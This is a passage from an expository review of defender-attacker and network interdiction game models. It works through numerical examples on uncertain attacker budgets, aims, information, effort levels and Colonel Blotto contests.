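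Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*, measured how much choosing the cut at random can help when link capacities are uncertain. Their interdictor cuts one link of a small network, and the user sees both the cut and the true capacities before sending traffic. The interdictor has 20 sample sets of capacities but doesn't fully trust their probabilities. Sadana and Delage ran 100 cases at each of six levels of distrust.

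When the planner trusted the probabilities completely, randomising never helped. At the highest level of distrust, it improved her worst-case result in 22 of the 100 cases. The gain was at least 1 per cent in only eight of these, where it averaged 4.67 per cent. A further test on 100,000 new scenarios covered only the 26 cases, across all levels of distrust, with gains of at least 1 per cent. The randomised plan did better every time, by 17 to 19 per cent on average at the three highest levels. The test left out cases with smaller gains, so these figures don't show what a typical planner would save.

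### Bad draws

With the two-attack mix, the defender loses 15 on average, but if the attacker attacks B1 and B2, her loss on any given day is either 0 or 30, with equal probability. If a loss of 30 would make the system collapse, she may prefer to protect B1 every day.

Sadana and Delage show that averaging over the random draw too early can even lead to a plan that is worse in every respect. Suppose an interdictor can block two of three routes across a river. Two tunnels carry 10 units each, and a bridge carries 9. Repairs will reduce one tunnel's capacity by 4, but she doesn't know which, and snow has a 50 per cent chance of reducing the bridge's capacity by 4. If she blocks the bridge and one tunnel chosen by coin toss, 10 or 6 units get through with equal probability. If she blocks both tunnels, 9 or 5 get through with equal probability, which is better for her. But a method that averages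 over the coin toss first scores the random plan as a certain 8. If it then plans for the worse case, in which there is no snow, it scores blocking both tunnels as 9 and picks the random plan.

Their remedy is to assess the random draw and the capacities together, using the average of the worst outcomes. However, their tests averaged the worst 95 per cent of outcomes, which is close to averaging all of them. The tests therefore provide little evidence about planners who mainly fear disasters.

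Officials also have to justify the draw afterwards. If an attacker destroys A on a day when the defender protected C, someone will ask why she left a site worth 20 open to protect one worth 5. She can reply that the attacker would have adapted to any fixed rule, and she can publish how she set the probabilities once they are no longer in use. Against one attack, though, the mix only reduces the average loss from 5 to 4, and many officials would reasonably decide this isn't worth the risk. Against two attacks, the mix saves 10, which is much easier to justify.

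She can also restrict the draw to plans she would be willing to justify on their own. If she never protects C, her lowest average loss against one attack rises from 4 to 5, and she can still use either mix of A and B1.

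## What if the attacker wants something other than the defender's greatest loss?

Most of the models so far assume that the attacker wants to cause the defender's greatest loss, but real attackers often want something else. A thief looks for goods he can sell, and a terrorist group may care more about publicity than about repair bills. The proof that the largest budget is worst for the defender doesn't cover such attackers, because one with a larger budget may spend the extra money on a target that matters less to the defender.

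### A larger budget can do less harm

Suppose target X costs 1 to attack, is worth 5 to the attacker, and costs the defender 10 if she loses it. Target Y costs 2 to attack, is worth 8 to the attacker, and costs the defender 4. She can protect one target for a fee of 1. The table shows her total cost, including the fee.

| Plan | Budget of 1 | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect nothing | 10 | 4 | 14 |
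| Protect X | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Protect Y | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With a budget of 1, the attacker can afford only X. With a budget of 2, he prefers Y, so the defender should protect nothing and let him take Y. Protecting X would waste the fee, because he wouldn't attack X anyway.

If she thinks both budgets are possible and wants to minimise her largest loss, she should protect X, which caps the loss at 5. If she plans only for the strongest attacker, she leaves X open and loses 10 if his budget is 1. Compared with protecting nothing, protecting X raises her loss by 1 if the budget is 2 but lowers it by 9 if the budget is 1. It therefore also has the lower expected loss if the smaller budget is more than 10 per cent likely.

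A larger budget still never leaves the attacker worse off, but here it can leave the defender better off too.

If the attacker might also have a budget of 3, planning for the largest budget gives the right answer again, because with 3 he can attack both targets. The defender can't know this without checking the smaller budgets too.

The example doesn't depend on the fee. Suppose protection is free and there is a third target, Z, which costs 2 to attack and is worth 7 to the attacker but is a loss of only 3 to the defender. If his budget is 2, she should protect Y, which diverts him to Z. If his budget is 1, that plan leaves X open and she loses 10. Protecting X limits her loss to 4 in both cases.

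To get around this problem, the defender can assume that the attacker will do as much harm as his budget allows, whatever he wants. The largest budget is then the worst case again, and in the original example she protects X. Her loss can't exceed the planned figure, but she may use resources to prevent attacks that nobody wants to make.

### Several targets and limited budgets

*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2017) also lets the two sides value targets differently. Each side divides a limited budget among many targets. In the paper's results for US infrastructure and urban areas, the attacker spends more on targets he values highly and less on those the defender values highly, because the defender makes them harder to attack.

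As the attacker's budget grows, he concentrates less on the most valuable target and spreads his effort over more targets. The defender should put a larger share of her money into the most valuable target when her budget is small.

*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* also compares the full model with one in which the defender assumes that only one target will be attacked. Her expected losses are higher if she makes that assumption and several attacks come. When she moves first, they can't be lower, because the comparison evaluates her plan against the same attacker for which the full model's plan is optimal. The comparison doesn't test what happens if she prepares for several attacks and only one comes. Both sides' budgets are also known, so the result is evidence about the harm from a wrong budget assumption, but not about how well hedging works.

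### Uncertain aims

In the example with X and Y, the defender knew what each target was worth to the attacker. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, drop that assumption. They place each of the attacker's valuations in an interval, without specifying which values in the interval are more likely, and look for a defence that is robust across the intervals.

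The uncertainty here is about the attacker's aims, not his budget. The paper's terms can be misleading because it borrows "budget of uncertainty" and "price of robustness" from Bertsimas and Sim. The budget of uncertainty limits how wrong the valuations can be, and the "defensive budget" in the title is the defender's money.

Uncertainty about the attacker's aims can change the defender's choice even when she knows his budget. Suppose his budget is 2. If X is worth between 4 and 6 to him and Y between 7 and 9, he always prefers Y, and she should protect nothing. If the ranges widen to 3–7 and 6–10, he may prefer X, so the worst-case plan protects it. If she can assign a probability to his preferring X, she should protect X when that probability is above one in six.

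The best defense also depends on the attacker's attitude to risk. Zhang, Zhuang and Jose (2017), in *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game*, find that the target the attacker values highly should get more protection if he likes risk and less if he avoids it. Wrongly treating him as indifferent to risk raises the expected damage, especially if he likes risk.

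An attacker may also ignore the defences. Nikoofal and Gümüs's *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation* compares a strategic attacker, who takes the defences into account when he picks a target, with a nonstrategic one, who attacks his favourite target regardless. The defender should spread her money so that the expected damage is the same across targets if the attacker is strategic, but concentrate it on a few targets if he is nonstrategic.

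They conclude that the defender gains more from learning which kind of attacker she faces than from learning a nonstrategic attacker's favourite target. One reason is that her defences can influence only the strategic attacker's choice of target. Both kinds of information lose their value once she has enough money.

Their evidence that nonstrategic attackers exist is less convincing. They point out that New York and Boston, both involved in the September 2001 attacks, were among the urban areas that received the most homeland-security money between 2000 and 2008. But most of that period came after the attacks, so the money may have been a response to them.

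### Several uncertainties at once

A defender may be unsure of the attacker's aims, his reasoning and what he has seen, all at the same time. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, combine these in a game where she protects each target with some probability and he attacks one. Their model allows for errors in four things:

- how much he values each target
- how closely guards follow her plan
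- how accurately he observes it
- how reliably he picks the best target.

Each target has a lowest and a highest payoff that the attacker might expect. A rational attacker could attack any target whose highest payoff is at least as good as the highest of all the targets' lowest payoffs. The defender then prepares for whichever of these targets would hurt her most. In the X and Y example, this test rules out X with the narrower ranges but not with the wider ones.

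They assume only that an attacker who isn't fully rational is at least as likely to attack a more attractive target as a less attractive one. Assuming he might do anything would be more cautious, but they say it can lead to extremely conservative plans.

In tests with six targets and small errors of every kind, the exact method gave the defender an average worst-case score of 0.19. Three earlier methods, each designed for fewer kinds of error, scored −0.06, −0.26 and −0.97. Rewards in these games ranged from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1, so the 0.25 gap between the exact method and the best earlier one is fairly small. In tests with 80 targets, larger errors and a rational attacker, a faster method scored −2.06, while two of the earlier methods scored about −2.8.

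The new methods are designed to maximise the score that the tests measure, so it is not surprising that they outperform the older ones. Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by tuning two of the older methods to do as well as possible. The exact method is slow, however, and took 85 seconds for only nine targets when errors of every kind were large.

None of this covers an uncertain attack budget, because the attacker always chooses a single target. A planner could treat the number of attacks as another uncertainty, but the method would then have to consider combinations of targets, which far outnumber the individual targets.

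### When the two sides have different information

The two sides may also disagree about the system itself. *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (Punla-Green, Mitchell and colleagues) models an interdictor who lengthens some links of a network and an evader who then takes the route he believes is shortest. The evader trusts the advertised effect of each interdiction, while the interdictor worries that some will work less well than advertised.

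Suppose every route crosses one bridge and then follows either road P, for a total length of 5, or road Q, for a total of 8. The interdictor can place one sensor. A sensor on the bridge should add 6 to both routes, making the shortest 11. A sensor on road P should add 10 to that route, so the evader would take road Q, for a length of 8. If the sensor turns out to be useless, the evader's route has length 5 under the bridge plan but still 8 under the road P plan, because he believes the sensor works and avoids road P.

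The robust plan is therefore to interdict road P, although the bridge looks better if everything goes as expected. Punla-Green and colleagues describe the same benefit in their method, which keeps the interdictor from relying on an obvious plan that works only if key interdictions perform as expected.

This depends on the evader not knowing that the sensor on road P is useless. If he finds out, he takes P, and the length is 5 again. Punla-Green and colleagues accept that their assumption fits road networks less well, since an evader can observe conditions on the day, but they still use the Sioux Falls road network as their case study.

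In *Data-driven interdiction with asymmetric cost uncertainty*, Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025) let each side estimate the user's profits from its own data. Their example has four items with true average profits of 5, 6, 9 and 10. The interdictor can block up to two items, and the user then picks one. With full information, the interdictor blocks the items worth 9 and 10, and the user earns 6.

Now suppose each side has five observations. The defender's averages for the four items are 9, 10, 7 and 8, and the attacker's are 4, 5, 10 and 11. If she assumes he shares her estimates, she blocks the first two items, and he takes the last one and earns 10. If she knows his estimates, she blocks only the last item. He then takes the third, which she believes is worth 7 but actually earns him 9.

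She leaves the third item open as bait, just as the defender leaves Y open in the earlier example. It backfires because her own data are wrong. Knowing his beliefs still helps her a little, but she would have done better to know the true profits. (Ketkov and Prokopyev invented the observations to make the models disagree, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.)

Ties also matter more when the two sides have different aims or beliefs. If Y were worth only 5 to the attacker in the first example, he wouldn't care which target he attacked, but the defender would lose 10 if he attacked X and only 4 if he attacked Y. Ketkov and Prokopyev follow most of the literature in assuming that the second player breaks ties in the first player's favour, but a cautious planner should assume that he breaks them against the first player.

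### An attacker who chooses his budget

So far the attacker's budget, r, has been a fixed number that the planner may not know. But the attacker may instead decide how much to spend after seeing the defence. The planner's choice of plan then affects r, so she can't assign probabilities to r before choosing the plan.

In the earlier example with sites A, B1, B2 and C, suppose the attacker pays 12 for each strike and gains whatever the defender loses. If she protects B1, he destroys only A, paying 12 and gaining 20. If she protects A, he destroys B1 and B2, paying 24 and gaining 30. She therefore loses 10 less by protecting B1.

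A defender who has protected B1 for years will have seen only single attacks. She may conclude that the attacker's budget is 1 and switch to protecting A, the best plan against one attack, but the attacker will then start making two attacks.

If each strike costs the attacker 16, protecting A deters him completely, while protecting B1 still leaves A worth attacking. The defender therefore needs to know what strikes cost him, rather than how many he has made. A worst-case planner should assume the lowest cost she considers possible, because he makes at least as many strikes when the cost falls, and he adds strikes only if they do more damage. This argument also assumes that he values damage as she does.

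The attacker can also vary how hard he tries. In the model of Nikoofal and Gümüs, if the defender spends D on a target and he spends A on attacking it, the chance of damage is

1 − exp(−λA / D),

where λ measures how effective attacks are. If the target is worth v to him, his best effort is (D/λ) · ln(λv/D), or nothing if D is at least λv. With v = 10 and λ = 1, this gives:

| Spent on protection | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage |
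|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

In this model, the attacker's effort first rises and then falls as protection increases. The chance of damage falls throughout, but a planner who treats the attacker's effort as fixed will misjudge the value of protection. She would expect an increase from 1 to 3.7 units to cut the chance of damage from 90 to 47 per cent, but it falls only to 63 per cent. For an increase from 5 to 8 units, she would expect the chance to fall to 35 per cent, but it falls to 20 per cent.

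*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) describes the same two reactions. An attacker may try harder to make up for better protection, or give up because attacking is no longer worthwhile. It points out that these reactions can change how a government should divide its money between terrorism and natural disasters, since an earthquake doesn't react to the defences.

In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker's effort also rises and then falls, peaking at about 37 per cent of the most that his potential gain could justify. The peak in the table is also 37 per cent of the target's value, but this match isn't independent evidence, because both models use an exponential formula for the chance of success.

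*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a different formula, for a race to find a software vulnerability. If the speed of repairs is fixed, the attacker's effort peaks when the defender's rate of discovery is 25 per cent of what she needs to deter him. With the exponential formula used in the table, it peaks at 37 per cent of the protection needed. The attacker's effort therefore rises and then falls under both formulas, but it peaks at different points.

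Full deterrence can be worth paying for. In one example from the 2022 paper, a breach is a gain of 10 for the attacker and a loss of 10 for the defender. If the defender does nothing, each unit of attack effort has a 75 per cent chance of success. She has to spend 6.88 to cut this to about 10 per cent, the level needed to deter him. If she spends nothing, her expected loss in the model is about 9.3.

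The defender also has to act first and let the attacker see what she has done. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), a defender who moves first can protect every vulnerable facility just enough that attacking is no longer worthwhile, and she has no reason to spend more. This couldn't last if both sides moved at once, because a defender who expected no attack would stop paying for protection.

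Deterrence doesn't remove the uncertainty, since the threshold depends on what the attacker gains and pays. But a small mistake needn't be a disaster. If the defender in the table spends 10 and the target is really worth 12 to the attacker, he will attack, but with only a 17 per cent chance of causing damage.

### Contests with secret budgets

Colonel Blotto games come closest to the original question of an unknown budget. The players divide their resources among several contests, and whoever commits the most to a contest wins it. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's plans.

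Adamo and Matros (2009), in *A Blotto game with Incomplete Information*, study players who each know only their own budget. Under a condition on how budgets are distributed, every player divides their budget in proportion to the value of the prizes. If there are two prizes and one is worth three times as much as the other, each player puts 75 per cent into the first and 25 per cent into the second, whatever the size of their budget. Uncertainty about the other side's budget then does not change the plan, and the player with the largest budget wins every prize.

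With two players, the condition requires that larger budgets are never more likely than smaller ones. To see why this matters, suppose a player with 0.8 units is almost sure that the opponent has 1 unit and will put 0.75 into the first prize and 0.25 into the second. Splitting the 0.8 units in the same proportion would lose both prizes, but putting 0.76 into the first would win three-quarters of the total value. With enough players, the condition fails for any distribution of budgets.

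The same numbers show why the result doesn't apply to fortification. If a defender divides 1 unit between the sites in proportion to their value, and the attacker can see the division, an attacker with only 0.8 units can win the more valuable site by putting 0.76 into it.

Hiding only one side's budget gives a different result. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, in *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games*, study a variant in which players randomize their allocations and must stay within budget only on average. One side's budget is known, and the other's has two possible values.

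Suppose the defender has 1 unit and the attacker has 1 or 2, with equal probability. In the solution, she wins a third of the contests on average, the same as if he had 1.5 units for certain. If she knew his budget, she would win half the contests against 1 unit and a quarter against 2, an average of 37.5 per cent. Not knowing his budget lowers her average by about four percentage points.

If the possible budgets are 1 and 5, she should stop competing with the richer attacker. *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021), another version of the same work, gives this result for budgets that are far enough apart. She then wins half the contests if his budget is 1 and none if it is 5. If she planned for a budget of 5 instead, she would win 10 per cent against that budget but only 18 per cent against a budget of 1. If the two budgets are equally likely, planning for the larger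 one would lower her average from 25 to 14 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the monotonicity proof, because the richer attacker does more harm than the weaker one whichever plan the planner uses. A planner who cares only about the worst case would still choose the plan that wins 10 per cent against the richer attacker. But that attacker will win almost everything under either plan, so the planner gives up a lot against the weaker attacker to gain very little against the richer one.

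These games also assume that unspent resources are worthless. In *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, Roberson and Kvasov let players keep what they don't use, with both budgets known. The usual pattern of play changes only in scale until the gap between the budgets passes a certain size, after which the solution is different. A planner who worries about a much richer attacker therefore also has to consider what else the attacker could do with his money.
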